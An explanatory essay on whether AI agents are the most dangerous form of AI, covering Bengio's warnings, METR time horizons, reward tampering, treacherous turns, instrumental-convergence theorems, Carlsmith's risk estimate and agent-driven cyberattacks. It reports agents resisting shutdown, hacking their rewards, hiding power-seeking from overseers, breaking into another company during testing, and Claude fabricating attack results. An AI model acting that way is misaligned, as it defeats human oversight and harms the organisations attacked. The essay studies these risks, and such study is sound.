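# Whether AI agents are the most dangerous form of AI, and whether their benefits could be transformative

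## What is an AI agent, and who calls agents the most dangerous kind of AI?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with little supervision. Most current agents run on large language models, which also power chatbots. A developer turns a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that feeds the model observations, carries out its outputs as actions and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The leading AI companies now aim to build general agents that could do most of the work people do. Some well-known researchers consider this the most dangerous course AI development could take. Others expect agents to speed up science and raise economic output, and many people hold both views.

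Someone who asks a language model where to eat on Friday gets a recommendation with reasons, then decides whether to book. Suppose the same person gives the model a web browser, a calendar and a payment card, and asks it to arrange the dinner. The model finds that the restaurant has no table at eight, checks the calendar, books a table for half past seven, pays the deposit and writes to the guests. The underlying model may be identical in both cases, but in the second it makes half a dozen decisions before anyone checks any of them. If it misreads the date, it will have paid the deposit before anyone notices.

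### Degrees of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI and has become the best-known critic of agents.

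Affordances are the actions open to a system. The paper's extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. An AI confined to an isolated test computer can do slightly more, because it can influence the people who read its output. Internet access greatly expands what an AI can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so a system that can act only online is less restricted than it may seem.

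Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to prefer some outcomes and choose actions that bring them about. This is clearest when something goes wrong. If eight o'clock is full, a simple booking script stops, while the agent in the example tries another time because it is still working towards the dinner. A chess program can pursue its goal by searching through thousands of continuations, but a neural network that learned a form of planning in training may propose a strong move at once, without visible deliberation.

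In this scheme, intelligence covers knowledge and the reasoning that uses it. This includes planning, which is reasoning about which sequence of actions is most likely to succeed.

A designer can adjust each of these components separately. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing a system's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. The dinner agent, for example, could have a spending limit and access to a single booking site. Researchers disagree about where on these scales a system starts to count as an agent, but Bengio and colleagues are warning about general systems at the high end of all three, with more than human ability, wide access to the world and goals of their own.

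### The warning at Davos

Bengio brought the claim to a wide audience in January 2025 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where he said of building AI as agents, "This is the most dangerous path." Business Insider reported his remarks on 24 January. According to the summary in Best of AI's *An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents* (2025), he was most concerned about agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human ability in all areas. He wanted developers to build non-agentic systems that could control the agentic ones, and he called for heavy investment in monitoring and for national regulation. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, partly agreed. He also regarded the agentic era as a threshold, though his company continued to build agents.

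Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, sided with Bengio in a podcast that CNBC recorded at the same meeting. Both warned that the creators of agent-like AGI might lose control of it, according to the report that Newsio (2025) reposted. RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, dismissed the fear that AGI would spiral out of control when he appeared on a panel with Bengio. Ng said that people should see AI as a tool, one that would do immense good as it became cheaper. Bengio and colleagues also want useful tools, and they propose using the degree of agency to tell a tool from a dangerous competitor. Bengio and Ng disagree about whether the systems that companies are now building will remain tools.

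Bengio gives several reasons for singling out agents. "All of these scenarios come because we build machines that are agents," he said of the catastrophes he fears, in a speech covered by BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. His claim rests on the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running and to resist correction. He also told the World Economic Forum in an interview that people cannot check every step of a system that acts by itself. He thinks commercial pressure pushes companies in the wrong direction. He told Fortune (2026) that they pour resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and that agentic abilities had progressed exponentially, as he had expected.

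Bengio does not rule out agents permanently. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he spoke of a path towards safe agents that begins with Scientist AI, his proposed non-agentic system for explaining data and estimating probabilities.

By November 2026, Yoshua Bengio's emphasis had moved. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for a stop to the advance towards ever more capable systems of any design, and did not name agents as a class. He warned that intelligence can serve very bad ends, whether people's or the AI's own. He now expects trouble sooner than he did, citing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company. LawZero, the nonprofit where he directs research, has turned to shorter-term goals.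 It wants to show that developers can train AI in a way that does not lead almost systematically to reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward.

In 2025 he attributed the danger to agency combined with great capability. In the later interview he mainly emphasised capability, and he discussed people's misuse of AI alongside misbehaviour by AI itself. The two positions are compatible, but the second gives less support to the idea that agents alone are the problem. The press coverage also makes the claim look more widely held than it may be, since most of these reports repeat one man's judgement.

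### Three claims that people run together

Anyone who claims that agents are the most dangerous form of AI has to say what agents add to the dangers of AI that only answers questions, makes predictions or designs things. A long list of ways an agent could do harm is not enough to support the claim if a malicious person could do most of the same harm with a non-agentic system.

A separate claim is that agents could bring transformative benefits, changing the economy or science on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Both this claim and the claim about danger could be true, and they may rest on the same property, since a system that can work unattended for a month could do a lot of useful work or a lot of damage in that time. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a net present value on the order of 10 quadrillion US dollars, but the estimate is for human-level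 AI in general and doesn't show how much of that value would depend on agency.

A further claim is that agents need their own risk category, separate from misuse, accidents and the other categories that governments and companies already use. Someone could think agents extremely dangerous and still reject this claim. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence whose writing Bengio led, comes close to this position. By BetaKit's account, it found that more powerful agents will make existing risks worse and harder to manage. A regulator could also give agents their own category because they call for different safeguards, such as limits on permissions, without believing that they are the worst risk.

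### What "most dangerous" can mean

"Most dangerous" may refer to the worst outcome a technology could produce, its expected harm, or the harm it has done so far. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all such outcomes.

These measures of danger can rank the same systems differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a type of agent has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, and a non-agentic system is certain to contribute to 10,000 deaths. The agent has the worse possible outcome and the higher expected toll, at 800,000 deaths, although it has not yet hurt anyone. If the chance of catastrophe were one in ten million instead, the agent's expected toll would be 800 deaths. The non-agentic system would then be more dangerous by that standard, even though the agent's worst possible outcome would be unchanged.

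Bengio and colleagues argue mainly from the worst outcome. They focus on loss of control because it could lead to human extinction, though they concede that opinions on its probability vary. Because the severity is extreme and the likelihood unknown, they invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that one should not run such a risk before examining it carefully. This argument supports caution, but it does not rank agents by expected harm, which would require at least a rough probability. The closest the paper comes to giving one is citing surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Those researchers were judging the creation of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in general, and their answers do not isolate how much of the risk comes from agency.

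Among ways to judge how dangerous a kind of AI is, the record of past harm has the firmest evidence but supports the narrowest conclusions. Capable agents are new, and far more people have used chatbots, recommendation systems and image generators, and for longer. Few recorded harms from agents would therefore be weak evidence that agents are safe.

### How far agents have come

Bengio and colleagues argue that as an AI becomes more capable, humans are more likely to lose control of it, because escaping control takes skills such as hacking and deception, and that a more capable AI can also do more damage once it escapes. The most widely cited measure of agents' abilities is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluation group METR.

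METR's researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

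p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty, and says nothing about how many hours an agent can run unattended; on tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. METR gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

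METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore grew more than 270-fold in about three years, doubling at least once every four and a half months on average.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. To find the point where success drops to one half, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. Once an agent succeeds on nearly everything in the set, that point depends on a handful of the longest tasks or lies beyond them, and a small change in the data can move it a long way. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret because, as METR (2026) notes, all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most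 work that takes people months requires collaboration.

METR's newest measurement, dated 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve less trust than METR's own. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical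 arguments.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, though people worried about AI have used it as if it did. Of the three components, a time horizon mostly measures intelligence, because the test fixes the affordances and supplies the goal. An agent with a week-long time horizon but no network connection may be able to do less harm than a weaker one that has a company's passwords.

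Even as a measure of ability, the horizon may be too high. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are far tidier than real work, citing internal records from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that work, agents succeed about half the time at tasks of a few hours, far short of a week. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures tasks by the time a newcomer to the project would need, which is longer than an employee who knows it would take. Naam has the stronger case about agents' present ability, at least for this kind of work. Their improvement is much less open to dispute, since the same OpenAI estimates were 23% and 13% in March.

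## Why might an AI that pursues goals escape human control?

The argument that agents could escape control, which predates today's language models, begins with an agent whose goal differs from what people intended, because they specified it badly or the agent learned a different one in training. An agent that plans well will find that staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding correction help with almost any goal, including its own, so it will work against people who try to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to get around the people cleaning it up.

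### How an agent gets the wrong goal

Developers misspecify a goal when the instruction they write, or the behaviour they reward, differs from what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Bengio and colleagues doubt that more careful wording can solve the problem, because a complete instruction would have to rule out an exponentially large number of unacceptable actions. Legislators face the same difficulty with tax law, in which companies hire lawyers to find loopholes.

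A badly specified goal can do more harm as an agent becomes more capable. Suppose developers care about A, which they cannot measure, and train the agent on B, which usually rises with A. At first, improving B improves A. Beyond some point, the easiest ways to raise B no longer help A and may harm it. This is Goodhart's law, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with the probably fictional story of a factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight.

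An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its developers specify the right one, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. The goals "collect the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour and reward in training, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's training record which one it had learned.

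Language models can also pick up unintended goals from their training text. They first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people have goals, including survival and power. Bengio and colleagues argue that a prompt can lead a model to imitate a particular sort of person, and that the model may then adopt that person's goals, even though nobody requested them.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that all this happens but doubts that it leads to disaster. For example, an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. He also thinks the classic examples rely on systems too simple to understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, a model he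 describes as far from the best, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations.

The defenders answer that an agent may understand that people would object and carry on anyway, because the plan still scores higher. A model's reply to a hypothetical question is good evidence that it knows which plans people reject, but much weaker evidence of what it will do 300 steps into a task when a forbidden step would raise its score. The July 2026 break-in by agents under test at OpenAI is a reason to distinguish what a model knows from what it will do. Thorstad's reply does weaken the older picture of a machine that causes disaster by following orders too literally, but it doesn't resolve the worry about what agents are disposed to do.

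### Taking over the reward

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which people or software score an agent's behaviour and the training procedure adjusts the agent towards behaviour that scores higher. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, while reward tampering means taking control of the scoring mechanism. Bengio and colleagues compare an agent that tampers with its reward to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub. Once fully grown, the bear can take the fish from the trainer's hand without doing the tricks.

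In the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning, the source of reward is outside the agent's reach. In practice, the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a general agent with enough access could change it.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to escape human control. In training, a computer records a high number as the agent's reward whenever the agent pleases people. The agent could infer either that its reward depends on what people wanted or that it depends on the recorded number. Both explanations fit every training example because the number was always high when people were pleased. If the second is right, the agent can get the maximum reward at every step from then on by overwriting the number, whether or not it does anything useful. An agent that plans well therefore has reason to test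 the second explanation.

Tampering of this kind would bring the agent into conflict with people, who would repair the mechanism or switch the agent off. If the agent is maximising all its future reward, it needs to secure its power supply and spare parts and keep people from interfering for as long as possible. Bengio and colleagues say that a result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne shows that, under mild assumptions, tampering maximises long-term expected reward.

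Such an agent might give no warning before it tampers. Suppose honest work earns it 60% of the maximum reward, successful tampering earns the full amount, and a failed attempt means it never earns any reward again. The agent would expect more reward from tampering only if its chance of success were above 60%. At 50% it would behave well, but developers could not infer from its good record that it would tamper at 70%. Researchers call such a change in behavior a treacherous turn.

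The argument's weak point is the assumption that a trained agent pursues reward. The agent in the coin game received reward thousands of times and learned to run to the end of the level, so reward shaped its behaviour without becoming its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a more intelligent agent that understood its own training would recognise the recorded number as the common cause of all its past successes. They also cite experiments in which leading models carried out weak forms of tampering in situations that researchers had built for the purpose. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is convincing about an ideal maximiser of long-run reward, but it does not establish whether ordinary training produces anything close to one, which is an empirical question.

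### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The more general argument applies even if the agent doesn't care about reward. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Survival is one of these aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's summary, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee also has reason to stop its developers from retraining it to fetch tea, because it would then fetch less coffee.

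An AI can pursue goals without having feelings. Having a goal here means only selecting actions according to the outcomes they bring about, as a chess program does when it defends its king without being afraid of losing it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his old arguments among those that come to mind first and already have well-known answers, though he remains very unsure how large the risk is.

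A small model shows the effect. An agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or continue and then choose among N final states. Draw a value for each of the N + 1 states independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each state is equally likely to be the best, and therefore

P(continuing is best) = N / (N + 1)

With three ways to continue, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%. The agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of many possible states, not because it places special value on survival.

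Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2021 for a much wider class of problems, which Thorstad sets out in detail. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, given all the reward functions it might have:

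Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the value of the best course of action starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still achieve, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

The first theorem says that if one state leads to everything another does, after relabelling the states, and possibly to more, then it has at least as much power under "most" reward functions. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any set of beliefs about the rewards, swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each side. The second theorem gives conditions under which the best action tends to lead towards the larger set of options. Shutdown ranks low under both theorems because an agent that enters it can go nowhere else. Likewise,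 in the small model, four different values can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value lies outside shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents that plan for the long term would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

### What the count assumes

These counts support a forecast only if every way of shuffling the values is about equally likely to describe a real agent. Critics reject this assumption because developers do not draw goals at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), point out that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. The great majority of functions that fit a set of training data give nonsense on new data, but neural networks do generalise, because training heavily favours some functions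 over others.

Thorstad's objection concerns individual agents. If an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less, it shuts down. What it would have done if those values had been shuffled among the states is irrelevant, unless slightly different training could easily have shuffled them. He also proposes the absurd remedy of replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so Turner and colleagues' way of counting implies that most agents would go there and that the danger is easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see all of Dreamland as more or less one state, then the number of states was never a reliable guide to behaviour.

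The small model's results depend heavily on what the agent values. If training reliably gives shutdown a value of 0.9 and the other values are uniform between 0 and 1, continuing is best with probability 1 − 0.9^N. That is 27% for three options, well below the original 75%, but over 99.9% for a hundred. If training makes shutdown on request the best state, the probability is zero however many options there are. If shutdown's value is random again, but the hundred options are so alike that they share one random value, the probability is 50%. Developers can overcome the effect of having many options by training the right values into the agent, but a fairly strong preference for obeying may not be enough if the alternatives are numerous and varied.

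J. Dmitri Gallow, who wrote about "instrumental divergence", accepts for the sake of argument the assumption critics like least, that an agent's basic desires are random. Even then, he finds only biases towards certain choices, including those that keep options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that getting rid of human control might close options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with.

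*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on random goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from assumptions about the agent's persistence. It also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. For example, suppose a task is worth 100 points to an agent and there is a 5% chance that someone will halt it. Escaping that chance is worth at most 5 points. If the agent's other values count disobedience as a loss of 10 points, it will leave the off switch alone despite the incentive.

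AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent whose goal is easy to satisfy, or concerns only the near future, may have no interest in controlling everything. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is partly true but may have little predictive value, because it is often impossible to tell which option would bring an agent more power without knowing its goals. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, it is more useful for predicting the behavior of the systems Bengio fears than that of today's agents.

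Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims of very different strength as one. The weakest is that power would help with most goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will seek some power, and the strongest is that many will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, which requires agents that care very little about what they would destroy. The theorems do not show that developers will build such agents, but they do give developers a good reason not to expect obedience to shutdown as a by-product of some other goal.

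### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how likely the whole argument was to be true. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considers systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They plan as agents, making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

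| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
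| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise in the report. He calls his numbers unstable. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

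Readers can use the table to find which premises they disagree with. Someone who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the first two can set both to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9% if the others stay the same. The estimate then depends on whether safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and on whether people stop the damage in time. Carlsmith himself was most doubtful about these points. He thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be very far from the end of human control.

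A common objection is that extinction depends on a long chain of assumptions, each of which could be false. Six premises that are each 80% likely, for example, multiply to only 26%. Carlsmith replies that this method can understate the risk. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. They may also underestimate how much more likely the later premises become if the early ones are true. Some catastrophes would not require all six premises, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. When he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to his first answer by then.

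The argument could therefore be right despite its many steps, but calling the outcome nearly certain would require strong evidence for every one of them. Carlsmith also has a doubt that the arithmetic doesn't address. He says his picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with share this concern.

### Whether ordinary safeguards are enough

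Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that people must perfect an AI's goals before they can control it. In 2023, Narayanan had argued with Lazar and Howard, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they say a system has only to the extent that people and institutions grant it access. They argue that engineers can control AI as they already control other dangerous and unreliable systems, by limiting permissions, monitoring, auditing and installing automatic cut-offs.

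They also think the story of the over-literal machine is wrong about how organisations adopt technology. A company tries an untested system on work where mistakes do little harm before trusting it with important decisions. A machine that ruined things through lack of common sense would fail at that stage, long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

This reply works well against clumsy agents but less well against the agent with a 60% threshold, which passes every early test because passing is its best policy. Carlsmith likewise argues that a misaligned agent already in use may, if it has long-term goals, keep behaving well for as long as open defiance is too risky. Developers also can't simply punish power-seeking when they see it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may teach an agent to seek power more discreetly, or only where no one is watching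 closely.

Institutions can fail as well. Safeguards cost money and slow firms down, so without coordination, firms that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that regulation, liability and customers penalise careless firms. Carlsmith expects these pressures to help, along with warnings from smaller failures, which is partly why he gives his fourth premise only 65%. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how reliable these pressures will be once agents are more capable than their human supervisors.

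For now, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one important point. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that companies can still shut off rogue systems. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them that AI escaping a laboratory and killing millions is very far away. But the July 2026 break-in happened at a leading developer during a test, where containment should have been at its strongest. Ordinary engineering may be able to control agents, but that incident shows that developers cannot be counted on to apply it well.

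### Taking away one component of agency

If an agent needs goals, intelligence and wide access to the world to escape human control, taking away any one of these should remove most of the risk. Bengio and colleagues follow this logic in proposing ways to limit each of them. How well this works depends on which one developers remove and whether it stays removed.

Limiting the ways an AI can act on the world is the most familiar method of control, but an AI can sometimes get around the limits. Bengio and colleagues worry that even an isolated system, if it were persuasive enough, could get the people who read its output to act for it. Blocking its output too would make the system safe but useless. An AI that is good at hacking may also be able to widen its own access, so this method is weakest for the most intelligent systems.

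Limiting an AI's intelligence to one field is more reliable. A chess engine far better than any human cannot plan an escape, because it has no information about people or computers. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow systems without skills such as persuasion and hacking could offer strong assurances of safety even if they were superhuman in their own field. The two exceptions they name are that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and that one might find a way to build a more capable version of itself. Restricting how far ahead an agent plans also helps, because the benefits of tampering and takeover take a long time to arrive, and an agent that counts only the next ten minutes of reward has little to gain from either.

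A system without goals has no preferences among outcomes, so shutdown would not frustrate any, and the calculations about final states do not apply to it. However, developers cannot easily confirm that a model trained on human text has no such preferences. Users can also restore the goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask even their own non-agentic system what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. That loop is the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent, and anyone with unrestricted access to the model could write the code for it.

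## How do agents change misuse, security failures and accidents?

An agent can do harm even if it has no unintended goals. A criminal can give it a harmful task, an outsider can trick it into following their instructions, or it can make a mistake while doing what its owner asked. AI that only answers questions can contribute to all these problems too, so the issue is how much worse they become when the AI can act.

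### Agents in place of accomplices

A chatbot can suggest what a hacker should try next, but the hacker still has to try it and interpret the result. Breaking into a large organisation can take several skilled people weeks of such work, and a criminal has to find them, pay them and trust them not to talk. An agent can do much of that work for the price of the computing.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using its coding agent to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

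Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise two dozen attacks at once.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

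Criminals and lone activists have since adopted the same way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack rather than just giving advice.

| Who directed the agents | Some of the results |
|---|---|
| A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body |
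| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work |
| One French-speaking activist | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform |

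Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also from Anthropic, questions the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are. Both claims depend on the company's judgement of what the attackers could have done without AI, since nobody ran the same attacks without it. Anthropic can also see only how people use its own models, and it chose the most notable cases, which it says are not typical.

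The security firm Check Point Research recorded an attack on nine Mexican government agencies that compromised some 400 million records, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. The attacker gave tasks to AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI and left them to work out the steps.

Automating labour doesn't guarantee that misuse will succeed. The Straits Times also describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to produce political content for about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people engaged with them. The agency's problem was a lack of readers. Agents help attackers most when a shortage of skilled labour is holding them back, as is often the case in hacking.

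### A simulated attack

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, the Mythos class, so the real cases do not show what the strongest agents could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this in a simulated company network it built. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second simulation,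 in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts per version, luck could account for some of the improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten.

An agent that fails seven times in ten would be too unreliable for a bank but might be good enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent and failure has no consequences, a 30% success rate gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Against a real victim, however, a failed attempt may raise the alarm. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the agent began with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

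Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release did not cause a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes. That is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the next few years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten both trends.

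### Amodei's botnet forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in an essay that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted by Franzen, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

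Amodei's forecast covers what misaligned agents could do between about March and September 2027. He based it on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he accepted that the attack did little economic damage but argued that a more capable swarm, no more misaligned than that one, could have caused a catastrophe. Criminals could attempt the same kind of attack using equally capable agents that obey them.

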